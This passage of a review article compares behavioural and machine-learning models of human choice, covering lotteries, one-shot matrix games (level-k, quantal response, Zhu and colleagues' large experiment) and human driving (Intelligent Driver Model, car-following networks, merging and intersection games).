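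For 25 of the Zurich lotteries, all with gains, cumulative prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28, meaning that on average it removed 72% of the baseline's error on hypothetical answers. It was 95% complete on the real answers, so it captures something about people beyond their preference for better lotteries, but much of its success comes from its flexibility. In Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, people put extra weight on outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. This theory is more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete, so the behaviour it rules out includes much of what people actually did.

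Prospect theory has this flexibility with only three parameters, probably because two-outcome lotteries are easy to fit. If utility is linear, the weight on the larger prize alone determines where the certainty equivalent falls between the two prizes. With more outcomes, the same probability-weighting curve has to produce several weights. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-outcome lotteries, so good predictions on those lotteries would be much stronger evidence for it.

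The parameter that sets the curvature of the probability weights makes prospect theory much more complete and only modestly less restrictive. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole weighting curve adds a lot of flexibility but improves predictions only a little. A version of prospect theory with the curvature parameter alone was both more complete and more restrictive than the two-parameter version of disappointment aversion.

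The results for models of games were very different. Data were eligible if people chose a dominant action at least a third of the time and a dominated one at most a third of the time, which is a weak condition. The models had to predict how often people chose each action, not just which action was most likely, so the completeness of the cognitive hierarchy model is lower than before.

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
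|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 44% |
| Level-1 with a Boltzmann rule | 1 | 0.970 | 73% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with a Boltzmann rule | 2 | 0.971 | 73% |

None of these models could fit much of the artificial data, so a completeness of 73% here is arguably more impressive than prospect theory's 95% on two-outcome lotteries. Adding the Boltzmann rule greatly improved the predictions while barely reducing restrictiveness.

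Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer restrictive theories partly because a flexible one may learn details of a dataset that don't transfer to other settings. The transfer tests by Andrews and colleagues are consistent with this only if flexibility is a matter of degree. Prospect theory isn't very restrictive on two-outcome lotteries, but it transferred more reliably than a random forest, which is even more flexible because, unlike prospect theory, it can violate dominance.

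Both measures score a theory using the parameters that best fit each dataset. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead treats a probability distribution over the parameters as part of the theory. Its measure, "probabilistic completeness", gives a theory a lower score if the distribution puts a lot of weight on parameters that predict badly. This is closer to the situation of someone who has to use a theory before seeing the data, for instance with parameters taken from an older experiment.

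### Risk and ambiguity

In *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*, Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017) used flexible models as a benchmark before completeness had a formula. They asked over 600 people to make a total of 6,000 choices about gambles with randomly drawn payoffs and probabilities. Too few people saw any one gamble for a lookup table to work, so they compared economic models with regularised regression, which uses many features and penalises large coefficients to avoid overfitting.

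Under risk, where people knew the probabilities, a version of expected utility with non-linear probability weights, as in prospect theory, predicted about as well as the regressions. The gambles had three outcomes. Prospect theory is less flexible with three outcomes than with two, so this result is somewhat better evidence for it than the Zurich result. Under ambiguity, where people did not know the probabilities, the standard economic models predicted worse than the regressions.

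Peysakhovich and Naecker describe machine-learning models as upper bounds on what a theory could explain, but 6,000 choices is not many for estimating such a bound. If a regression predicts better than a theory, the theory is missing something predictable, but a tie may only mean that both are missing it. The result for ambiguity is therefore more secure than the result for risk.

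## Predicting play in matrix games

Standard theories of choice predict worse when people don't know the probabilities, as Peysakhovich and Naecker found with gambles. In a game, nobody can state the probabilities, because they depend on what another person decides. The simplest kind is a matrix game, in which two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists both payoffs for every combination of actions. A player's choice depends on both their values and their beliefs about the other player, and an observer who sees only the choice has to separate the two.

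Zhu, Peterson and colleagues use this game as an illustration in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column player chooses C | Column player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Row player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If the row player thinks the other player will choose C with probability $q$, the expected payoff of B exceeds that of A by $32q-15$. So B is the better choice when $q$ is above about 47%.

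### Equilibrium, limited reasoning and noise

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, possibly random ones, from which neither player could gain by changing alone. In this game, C is never worse than D for the column player, and it is better if there is any chance of the row player choosing A. If the row player sometimes chose A, the column player would always choose C, and the row player's best reply to C is B. So the row player chooses B for certain in every equilibrium.

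Level-k models replace equilibrium with a few steps of reasoning. Levels 0 and 1 are the same as in the cognitive hierarchy model, but a level-2 player responds only to level-1 players. A level-1 row player expects C half the time, so B is worth 24.5 on average and A 23.5. A level-1 column player prefers C, which is worth 11 against a random opponent, compared with 4.5 for D. A level-2 row player therefore expects C for certain, which makes B worth 34 and A 17. Both levels prefer B, level 1 by a margin of 1 and level 2 by a margin of 17.

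In the cognitive hierarchy model, the reply also depends on how common each lower level is. If level-0 and level-1 players are equally common, a level-2 row player expects C 75% of the time, and B's advantage is 9. The usual version assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level alone determines all the proportions.

Without noise, every level above 0 chooses B. Quantal response adds noise by making better actions more likely, but not certain. If $q(b)$ is the probability that a player expects of the opponent's action $b$, then

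$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,EU(a')}},\qquad EU(a)=\sum_b q(b)\,u(a,b)$$

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to expected payoffs, and papers on games usually call the determinism parameter $\beta$ "precision". In a quantal response equilibrium, both players respond in this way to each other's actual choice rates. With $\beta=0.1$, the models predict very different behaviour in the example:

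| Row player | Expected chance of C | Advantage of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 50% | 1 | 52% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 62% | 4.9 | 62% |
| Level-2, expecting a noisy level-1 opponent | 66% | 6.0 | 65% |
| Level-2, expecting equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 | 75% | 9 | 71% |
| Level-2, expecting a level-1 opponent without noise | 100% | 17 | 85% |

We can't tell from the choice rate in one game which of these models is right. If 65% of people choose B, they might be level-1 players with a $\beta$ of 0.62 or level-2 players who expect C for certain and have a $\beta$ of 0.036. It's even harder to tell if players care about more than their own average payoff. A has the smaller spread of payoffs, and a level-1 player whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff would be indifferent between A and B, because 17 × 30 equals 34 × 15. A also gives the other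 person 20 or 7 instead of 2, so a generous player might choose it even knowing that B pays more.

### Pooling the laboratory experiments

Telling the models apart takes many games, but most early papers used about a dozen. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten published datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 observations. They fitted each model on some of the games and scored it on the others by the probability it gave to people's actual choices.

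Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium for this comparison, because in 82% of the games every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. They added a chance that players choose at random. Where a game had several equilibria, they also reported the score of whichever one fitted the test data best. Even with this unfair advantage, equilibrium predicted significantly worse than the best behavioural model on most of the datasets.

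Models based only on noisy replies predicted play better than models based only on limited reasoning on some datasets and worse on others. The best existing model, quantal level-k, combined the two. It has five parameters, and the estimates for the pooled data were about 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Most researchers had assumed that level-0 players were rare or didn't exist.

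The estimates also implied that level-2 players expect their opponents to be noisier than they really are. Level-1 players had a precision of 0.16 per US cent of payoff, but level-2 players responded as if it were 0.05. Level-2 players might really misjudge other people, but one who correctly expects some opponents to be level-0 would also behave as if opponents were noisy, and the model has no other way to represent that belief. Wright and Leyton-Brown also tried a cognitive hierarchy model with quantal responses and only two parameters, precision and the average level. It predicted slightly better than the five-parameter model, and they recommended it to other researchers.

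### A network that could reason in secret

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, trained a neural network on data from nine experiments without building in any account of how people think. The network applies the same weights to every cell of the payoff table and gives each cell the highest values in its row and column as inputs. Its predictions therefore don't depend on the order of the actions, and it can handle tables of any size. It predicted play better than a quantal cognitive hierarchy model with expert-designed rules for level-0 players. The best version of the network left out the optional layers that represent steps of reasoning about the opponent.

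D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) showed in *ElementaryNet* that the rest of the network can carry out strategic reasoning by itself, so this result doesn't imply that people reason little about each other, or that such reasoning doesn't matter for prediction. Their proof gives weights that make the network find the column containing the opponent's highest payoff, blank out the other columns, and make a quantal response to what is left. In the example game, the column player's highest payoff is 20, so the network would keep column C, compare 17 with 34, and favour B.

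They then built a network that provably cannot do this. Before any complicated processing, it reduces the two payoffs in each cell to one number, such as the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their difference. In the example, the sums are 37 and 37 for A, and 36 and 17 for B. Someone who saw only these sums couldn't work out what the column player wants or what the row player would gain by replying. The network may use several such numbers, but it must make a separate prediction from each and average the results.

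D'Eon and colleagues tested both networks on 12 experiments with 366 games and 26,553 observations. On its own, the restricted network predicted worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with two parameters. After they added one explicit level of strategic reasoning, it did about as well as the 2016 network with similar additions. So good predictions on these games do require some reasoning about the opponent, and a flexible network had been supplying it in a place where nobody was looking for it. (The explicit layers also improved the 2016 network on this larger collection, though they had not done so in 2016.)

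### Games built to make a theory fail

Existing experiments may also make a theory look more accurate than it is, because researchers chose the games. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) began with 86 laboratory games in which each player had three actions, and tried to predict the most common action in each game. Level-1 was right in 72% of the games, and a decision tree that used strategic features of each action was right in 77%.

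Fudenberg and Liang looked at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and level-1 did not. In one of them, the level-1 action paid 40, 100 or 0 (average about 47), while another action paid 45, 50 or 21 (average about 39). The safer action was chosen by 81% of players. All nine games had a similar alternative, with a slightly lower average and less variation. They therefore raised payoffs to a power $\alpha$ before averaging them, which makes players in the model averse to risk if $\alpha$ is below 1. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, for instance, the safer action in the game above has the higher average.

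The revised theory was right in 89% of games with randomly drawn payoffs, which were often strategically simpler than the laboratory games. To find harder cases, Fudenberg and Liang automated the search:

1. Use the data from the random games to train a rule that predicts how many people will follow the revised theory in any given game.
2. Draw new payoff tables at random and discard those in which the rule expects more than half of people to follow it.
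3. Continue until 200 games remain, and pay online workers to play them, with 40 people per game.

The theory did poorly on these games, as intended. A small decision tree trained on the new data suggested a different rule, that people choose their part of an equilibrium that is better for both players than any other equilibrium. Neither rule predicted well across all the games, but a hybrid that forecast which rule would work better in each game outperformed both. Peterson and colleagues later used their mixture of theories to reach a similar conclusion about gambles.

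### Thousands of games

Zhu and colleagues had a computer generate 1,208 games with two actions per player. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416 choice problems, about 17 times the number of games in Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection. They recruited 4,900 people in the United States through Prolific, and the 4,673 who finished made 93,460 decisions. Each person played 20 different games against 20 different opponents and saw no results until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and each person received a bonus of one cent per point from one randomly selected game.

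The models had to predict the share of people who chose each row. Their completeness here measures how far a model gets from random guessing towards the accuracy of an unconstrained neural network:

| Model | What varies from game to game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level-1, quantal response, risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Level-2, with separate beliefs about others' noise | Nothing | 86% |
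| Level-1 | Own noise | 91% |
| Level-2 | Own noise | 87% |
| Level-2 | Own noise and beliefs about others' noise | 96% |
| Mixture of levels | Both kinds of noise and the depth of reasoning | 97% |

All the models below the first row include quantal response and risk aversion. Even 22% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts play. In the 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues report a squared error of 0.1625 for it, compared with 0.0875 for random guessing. Its error is higher because it so often predicts with near certainty an action that many people avoid. The preprint's 24% completeness figure for Nash is based only on the share of variance explained, not on squared error.

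For the models in the lower half of the table, a neural network takes a game's eight payoffs as input and sets one or more parameters for that game. These parameters go into the ordinary level-k formulas, so the network can affect predictions only by changing how noisy the players are. Risk aversion is the same in every game.

Letting players' own noise vary from game to game in the level-1 model closed half of the gap to the unconstrained network. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point to the best level-2 model. Differences between games in how well people reply to their beliefs therefore seem to matter more than differences in how many steps ahead they think. But these scores also depend on how well each network trained. In the preprint, a level-2 model scored 74% when only beliefs about others' noise varied, but 86% when every parameter was fixed. The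 flexible version could have reproduced the fixed one, so its lower score probably reflects overfitting or a failure to find good weights.

The network scores 100% but isn't a perfect predictor. About 39 people faced each problem, so sampling error adds roughly 0.004 to every model's squared error, including the network's 0.0073. If 100% instead meant knowing the true choice rates, the network would be about 96% complete and the best behavioural model about 94%.

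### What makes a game hard

Zhu and colleagues write the determinism parameter as $\eta$ instead of $\beta$. They sometimes call it "noisiness", although a larger $\eta$ makes choices less noisy. When they report that choices respond less to expected utility in games with "below-median noisiness", they are referring to games with a below-median $\eta$, where choices are noisier.

The average $\eta$ was 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for what they believed about their opponents. In the fitted model, then, people expect others to be much noisier than they are themselves, which resembles the pattern that Wright and Leyton-Brown found. The same caution applies, because low precision in beliefs can stand in for a belief that some opponents choose at random. (These values are not comparable with the 0.1 in the earlier example, since the model first converts payoffs into risk-averse utilities.)

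To find out what makes games noisy, Zhu and colleagues computed a list of features for each game and used a regression that drops the less useful ones. The result is a complexity index, which estimates $-\eta$ from the payoffs, so a higher index means more noise. According to the weights in the preprint, these features had the largest effects:

- Games are less noisy if they have an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff.
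- They are noisier if the player's best possible payoff is higher than the opponent's best possible payoff.
- They are noisier if the player's own payoffs vary more, or if it takes more steps of reasoning to reach a stable choice.
- They are noisier if the player's own best possible payoff is higher, whatever the opponent could earn.
- They are noisier if the choice involves large trade-offs that nearly cancel out, which the paper calls excess dissimilarity.

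Excess dissimilarity is the average gap between the payoffs of a player's two actions across the opponent's actions, minus the gap between the two actions' average payoffs. In the example game, B's payoff is 17 higher than A's against C and 15 lower against D, so the average gap is 16. Their average payoffs differ by only 1, so the row player's excess dissimilarity is 15. The column player faces no trade-off, because C is never worse than D, so the column player's excess dissimilarity is zero.

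If the index measures difficulty, people should take longer over complex games and feel less sure of their choices. Response times in the main experiment rose with the index, with a correlation of 0.21. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and about 1,000 new participants, who rated how certain they were that they had made their best decision. The index correlated at 0.23 with response times and 0.24 with uncertainty. As in the main experiment, choices depended less on expected utility in the more complex games.

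The correlations all have the expected sign, but each accounts for only about 5% of the variation between games. The index explains a third of the variation in the fitted $\eta$, but the same features explain almost none of the variation in beliefs about others' noise.

### Noise that may not be noise

Peterson and colleagues' results on gambles left open whether a person's values change from problem to problem or only the amount of noise in their choices does. The results on games favour the second explanation, since a model with one utility curve for all games reached 96%. But the noise parameter captures anything that weakens the link between expected utility and choice, and a game's difficulty is only one possible cause.

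Another is the size of the payoffs. Suppose doubling every payoff in a game left people's choices unchanged. If utility is roughly linear over the range, the differences in expected utility would double and the fitted $\eta$ would have to halve, even though the game was no harder. Three of the features that raise the index tend to grow with the player's own payoffs: their variance, their maximum, and the amount by which this maximum exceeds the opponent's. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues had expected a higher maximum to make games less complex but found the opposite.

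Concern for the other player could have a similar effect. None of the models in the table gives weight to the opponent's payoff. If some people give up points to help an opponent who stands to earn less, their generosity will count as error, and there will be more of this error in unequal games. The gap between the players' best payoffs has the largest weight of any feature in the index, which fits this explanation but also fits the one based on payoff size. The checks against response times and uncertainty apply to the index as a whole, so they don't show which feature reflects real difficulty.

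A preference learner that keeps $\beta$ fixed will mistake hard games for games in which people care little about the outcome. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and 60% of people choose B, the learner infers that B is worth only about 4 points more than A, even if people expect a gain of 17 and are just bad at working it out. Letting the noise vary avoids this error, but the learner can then mistake generosity for confusion. One could test for this by adding the opponent's payoff to the utility function.

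### How far the results reach

The follow-up also tested the fitted models on new games and new people. According to the preprint, the squared error was 0.0203 for the fixed level-1 model and 0.0081 for the full model, both slightly lower than in the main experiment. However, this was a favourable test, because the new games were generated by the same procedure and the new participants came from the same website.

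All the games had two actions per player, small gains and no losses. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games without a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. This removes games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so both have a reason to be unpredictable. The models describe how average behaviour changes between games, not how people differ from each other.

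Participants saw no results, so the findings concern a person's first attempt at an unfamiliar game. People who play repeatedly can learn from their opponents. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) found that standard networks also predicted individual players' successive moves better than established behavioural models did, in games that were new to the networks. When given only a short stretch of earlier play, the networks needed economic information about the game to predict well.

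## Predicting human driving

Most drivers have practised dealing with each other for years, whereas participants in most matrix-game experiments play games they have never seen before. Traffic is therefore a good place to check whether laboratory models describe what people do when they know the task. A camera above a road can also record thousands of drivers in a day.

Driving is harder to model than a choice between two gambles. A driver can change speed or direction by any amount at any moment, so researchers have to decide what counts as an option. Some predict the car's acceleration, while others divide behaviour into manoeuvres such as "wait" and "turn". Drivers presumably want to arrive soon, avoid crashes and have a smooth ride, but researchers don't know how much each of these matters to them. Drivers also react to each other, so their choices depend on what they expect others to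 do. If a model predicts badly, it may be wrong about the reward, the options, the driver's beliefs or the choice rule.

### How researchers record traffic

In *FollowNet*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected about 80,900 car-following events from five public datasets. In each event, one car follows the same car for at least 15 seconds.

| Dataset | How it was recorded | Events |
|---|---|---|
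| HighD | Drone above six roads around Cologne | 12,540 |
| NGSIM | Cameras on high ground beside a California freeway | 1,930 |
| SPMD | Sensors in cars in a US government trial | 40,905 |
| Waymo | Cameras and laser scanners on self-driving cars | 1,440 |
| Lyft | Cameras and laser scanners on self-driving cars | 24,093 |

Other studies use drone footage, either from the INTERACTION dataset, recorded in the United States, Germany and China, or from a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada.

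These datasets are called naturalistic because people were driving normally, not taking part in an experiment. The recordings show where the cars went, but not where the drivers were looking or whether they were late. In some of the Lyft events, a self-driving car is following a human driver, so a model fitted to these events learns to predict how the software drives.

Measurement error is another problem, because researchers usually calculate acceleration from changes in position or speed. At ten frames per second, an error of one centimetre in a single position shifts the calculated acceleration at that moment by 2 m/s², as much as firm braking produces. Researchers therefore smooth the data first. The NGSIM recordings were noisy enough that Chen and colleagues used a reconstructed version.

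### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model sees the recorded situation at each moment and predicts the driver's next action. It then gets the next recorded situation, whatever it predicted. Researchers can score it by the average error in acceleration or by the likelihood of the recorded actions. (For a continuous action such as acceleration, this is a probability density.)

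In a closed-loop test, the model drives. It starts from a recorded situation, and each of its actions changes the situation it faces next. The usual score is the average displacement error, the average distance between the simulated position $\hat x_t$ and the recorded position $x_t$ over $T$ moments:

$$ADE=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lvert \hat x_t-x_t\rvert$$

Small errors can accumulate in a closed-loop test. Suppose a model always accelerates by 0.1 m/s² too much. Its open-loop error stays at 0.1 m/s² however long the test lasts. In a closed-loop test, if nothing corrects the error, the car is 1 m/s too fast and 5 metres too far forward after ten seconds.

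A model can do well in an open-loop test by repeating the driver's last action, because acceleration barely changes within a tenth of a second. When such a model drives on its own, it keeps repeating its own last action. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) left the car's own speed out of its networks' inputs because earlier studies had run into this problem.

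Scores based on distance can rate a more realistic model as worse when drivers could reasonably do different things. For example, half of all drivers might merge ahead of another car and end up 20 metres further forward than the half who wait. A model that always predicts the midpoint, where no driver ends up, would have a mean squared error of 100, while a model that picks one of the two real outcomes at random, with equal probability, would have an error of 200.

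### Following the car in front

The standard formula for car following is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce the kinds of traffic jam they had observed on German freeways. The model sets the car's acceleration to

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

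Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car in front, and $\Delta v$ is how fast the gap is closing. The other symbols are parameters:

- $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- $T$ is the time gap the driver wants to keep, and $s_0$ is the smallest acceptable distance.
- $a_{\max}$ is the highest acceleration, and $b$ is the deceleration the driver normally uses.

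The gap the driver wants at that moment, $s^*$, is larger at higher speeds and when the car in front is slower. The driver accelerates less as they approach their desired speed, and brakes when the gap is too small.

Take a driver with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum distance of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a normal deceleration of 2.25 m/s². The driver is going 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a car that is going 18 m/s. The desired gap is $2+30+40/3\approx 45.3$ metres, so the acceleration is

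$$a=1-\left(\tfrac{20}{30}\right)^4-\left(\tfrac{45.3}{40}\right)^2\approx 1-0.20-1.28=-0.48\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The driver brakes gently. If both cars were going 20 m/s, the desired gap would be 32 metres and the driver would speed up slightly, at 0.16 m/s². If the slower car were 15 metres ahead, the formula would give −8.3 m/s², an emergency stop. The braking term grows so quickly as the gap shrinks that the modelled car rarely hits anything.

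Chen and colleagues tested the IDM against three learned models. One was an ordinary neural network, and another a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of what has happened so far. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping close to the recorded gap and a penalty for crashing. Each model controlled the following car while the car in front repeated its recorded movements. The table gives the scores from the published version of *FollowNet*. The first number is the mean squared error of the gap in square metres, and the number in brackets is collisions per thousand events. SPMD has two parts.

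| Model | HighD | SPMD 1 | SPMD 2 | Waymo | NGSIM | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 27.5 (0) | 369.0 (0) | 138.7 (0) | 39.2 (0) | 55.0 (0) | 104.3 (0) |
| Ordinary network | 24.1 (40) | 56.0 (116) | 24.1 (24) | 16.8 (46) | 29.0 (3) | 26.1 (0) |
| Recurrent network | 22.9 (4) | 70.7 (110) | 22.5 (15) | 13.8 (5) | 23.9 (17) | 25.7 (0) |
| Reinforcement learning | 38.5 (0) | 199.4 (0) | 89.3 (0) | 33.9 (0) | 46.9 (0) | 87.0 (0) |

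The two networks trained directly on the recordings predict the gap better than the IDM on every dataset, often by a wide margin. In the first part of SPMD, the IDM's typical error is about 19 metres and the ordinary network's is about 7.5. But the ordinary network crashes in 291 of about 2,500 test events there, while the real drivers presumably didn't crash in any. A two-metre error adds the same amount to the squared error whether the real gap was 30 metres or one, but when the gap was one metre it can mean a collision.

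The IDM probably predicted less accurately partly because it had one set of parameters for all the drivers in a dataset. It could not represent both a cautious driver and a hurried one, whereas a recurrent network may be able to infer a driver's style from the first few seconds. Fitting the IDM to each driver would be a fairer test of the formula.

The reinforcement-learning model had no collisions and a lower error than the IDM on five of the six sets, but it didn't drive like a person. Its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 33.4 on HighD, compared with 0.09 for the IDM and 0.04 for the recurrent network. Training with a collision penalty led it to avoid crashes, but nothing in its reward discouraged it from constantly switching between accelerating and braking.

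The ordinary and recurrent networks also crashed more when they drove for longer. On 30-second events from HighD, the recurrent network still had the lowest error, at 31.2 compared with 46.8 for the IDM. But it crashed in 14 of about 200 events, or 71 per thousand, up from 4 per thousand in the 15-second events. The ordinary network's rate rose from 40 to 86 per thousand, while the reinforcement-learning model still had no collisions. Fewer events last 30 seconds, so the two networks may also have had too little data.

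### When the ranking changes with the test

Wei and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. They used 1,254 car-following trajectories, averaging 14 seconds, from a 175-metre stretch of Chinese highway in the INTERACTION data. They tested the IDM, two neural networks and a model based on active inference, the theory that people act to bring about the situations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty.

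In this model, the driver has a belief $b$ about the traffic situation and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each action has a cost $G(b,a)$, which is higher if the action is likely to lead away from the preferred situations or to leave the driver unsure what is happening. The driver then picks actions with probability

$$P(a\mid b)=\frac{e^{-G(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-G(b,a')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, but with the driver's own beliefs in the exponent.

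The researchers trained each model 15 times from different random starting points. On new vehicles in the same lanes, the models ranked as follows:

| Model | Predicting the next acceleration (open loop) | Matching the driver's path (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 1st | 2nd |
| Recurrent network | 2nd | 4th |
| Ordinary network | 3rd | 1st |
| IDM | 4th | 3rd |

When the models drove, the recurrent network fell from second place to last, and the ordinary network rose from third to first. All the path errors were between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, less than a car's length, so the practical differences were small. The IDM was the only model that never hit the car in front. Collision rates for the recurrent network and the active-inference model varied a lot with the random starting point.

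Wei and colleagues also tested the models on the opposite side of the highway, where traffic was faster and less dense. The networks and the active-inference model matched drivers' paths better there than in the original lanes, while the IDM did worse. Andrews and colleagues found the reverse with gambles, where theories transferred more reliably than flexible models. One possible reason is that the IDM's structure is less accurate than prospect theory's, so parameters that compensate for its errors in one kind of traffic are wrong in another. The change of lanes was also small, since the road and recording method stayed the same.

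### What the parameters say about the driver

The IDM's parameters, such as a desired speed and a desired gap, look like the driver's wishes, but different wishes can produce the same behaviour. In steady traffic, where the driver neither accelerates nor brakes, the driver in the earlier example keeps a gap of 35.7 metres at 20 m/s. A driver with a desired speed of 40 m/s instead of 30 and a desired time gap of 1.63 seconds instead of 1.5 keeps the same gap. The two drivers could be told apart from recordings at other speeds, but a 14-second recording in dense traffic may not include those speeds.

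A deeper problem, which Wei and colleagues point out, is that their method cannot distinguish a driver who likes to be close to the car in front from one who expects the gap to widen soon. To address this, they added a term to the training objective that favours accurate beliefs. In the fitted model, drivers most prefer to be 18 metres behind a car going at their own speed. This distance is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that drivers are roughly right about traffic. If many of them are too optimistic, they may want a larger gap.

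### Merging as a gamble

In interactions such as merging, drivers must also decide who goes first. The simplest models of this decision use a critical gap. They assume that a driver waiting at a stop sign will probably cross if the gap in traffic is longer than about 6 seconds, or merge if it is longer than about 4 seconds (*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, 2024).

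Gap-acceptance models predict whether a driver will accept a gap, while other models predict a whole path, which makes them hard to compare. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) describes a benchmark by Schumann and colleagues that allows the comparison. The benchmark trains one path-prediction model on drivers who accepted the gap and another on drivers who rejected it. If a gap-acceptance model gives a 70% chance of acceptance, the benchmark draws about 70% of the predicted paths from the first model and the rest from the second. Researchers can then calculate a displacement error for any gap-acceptance model, though part of that error comes from the path-prediction models.

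Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, treated merging into a roundabout as a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. A driver who yields knows what will happen. A driver who tries to go first may get through or may have to brake, depending on whether the other car slows down. The researchers built the model in four steps:

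1. Learn a utility function from recorded paths, based on speed, acceleration, jerk and the distance between the cars.
2. Use it to calculate the utility of yielding, of passing successfully and of having to brake.
3. Estimate the chance that the other car will yield from the difference in arrival times. If the merging car would arrive two seconds earlier, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 88\%$.
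4. Apply prospect theory's value and weighting functions, and fit their parameters with a Boltzmann choice rule.

The study used 67 pairs of cars from the INTERACTION dataset. The prospect-theory model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based only on arrival times and 97% for a neural network.

The network's score is misleading. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,680 one-second pieces and divided these at random between training and testing, so the network had usually been trained on other moments of the same merge. When they held out whole pairs of cars for testing, its accuracy fell to 65%. The other two scores equal 21/22 and 18/22, so the prospect-theory model may have beaten the simple rule by as few as three cases.

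The study also doesn't show that prospect theory predicts drivers better than expected utility does, because Sun and colleagues did not test an expected-utility model. Their reference point made every outcome a gain, so loss aversion had no effect. The value function had a fitted exponent of 0.98, which makes it almost a straight line. The fitted model is therefore essentially expected utility with distorted probabilities. It gives a 10% chance a weight of about 17% and a 90% chance a weight of about 76%, much as in experiments with gambles.

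But the probabilities came from the researchers' formula, not from the drivers. If the formula gives chances that are too close to 0 or 1, a curve that pulls them towards the middle will improve the predictions even if drivers judge the odds perfectly. (The printed equation also attaches the weight for "the other car yields" to the case in which it doesn't. This may be a misprint, but if the code has the same mistake, the curve is hard to interpret at all.)

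### Intersections as games

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 game-theoretic models on recordings of 3,649 vehicles at the Waterloo intersection. They set up a new game every second for each turning car, which gave 12,526 games. In each game, the drivers first choose a manoeuvre and then a path for the next five seconds. Utility depends on progress, distance from other vehicles and giving way to pedestrians. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights themselves and put half the total on giving way to pedestrians.

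The models belong to three families, all with quantal response. In the first, drivers don't reason about each other and either hope for the best outcome or guard against the worst. In the second, some drivers respond to others who behave that way. In the third, drivers play a Nash equilibrium but make errors. The models also differ in how many of the other cars' possible paths a driver considers.

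The noisy-equilibrium models did best overall. They fit the data best, and most of them gave the highest likelihood to held-out decisions over 30 random splits. The exception was the version in which drivers imagine only one path for each of the other cars, which predicted worst of all 25 models. Among the noisy-equilibrium models, versions in which drivers imagine the most extreme paths fit best, but versions in which they imagine moderate variations sometimes predicted new data better.

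This is surprising, because Nash equilibrium predicts matrix games badly. One reason may be that drivers have learned from practice what others usually do, and traffic rules settle many cases in advance. The scoring also helped, because when a game had several equilibria, a driver's error was measured from the closest one. Wright and Leyton-Brown gave equilibrium a similar advantage in their matrix games and it still predicted worse than the alternatives, so the scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

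The situation mattered more than the choice of model. In one of the best noisy-equilibrium models, the average determinism parameter was about 28 for drivers approaching a left turn and 386 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. Drivers may find left turns harder, but as in the matrix games, some of the apparent noise may come from motives the model omits, such as concern about the people waiting behind them.

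### Rules that match too much

The later study *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) used 1,678 games from the Waterloo intersection and from intersections in Germany. It scored each model by its match rate, the share of games in which the driver's behaviour was among those the model allowed. Each driver had a safety threshold between −1 and 1, and a model counted as matching if any threshold in that range allowed the driver's behaviour.

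| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating rule | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Non-accommodating rule | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
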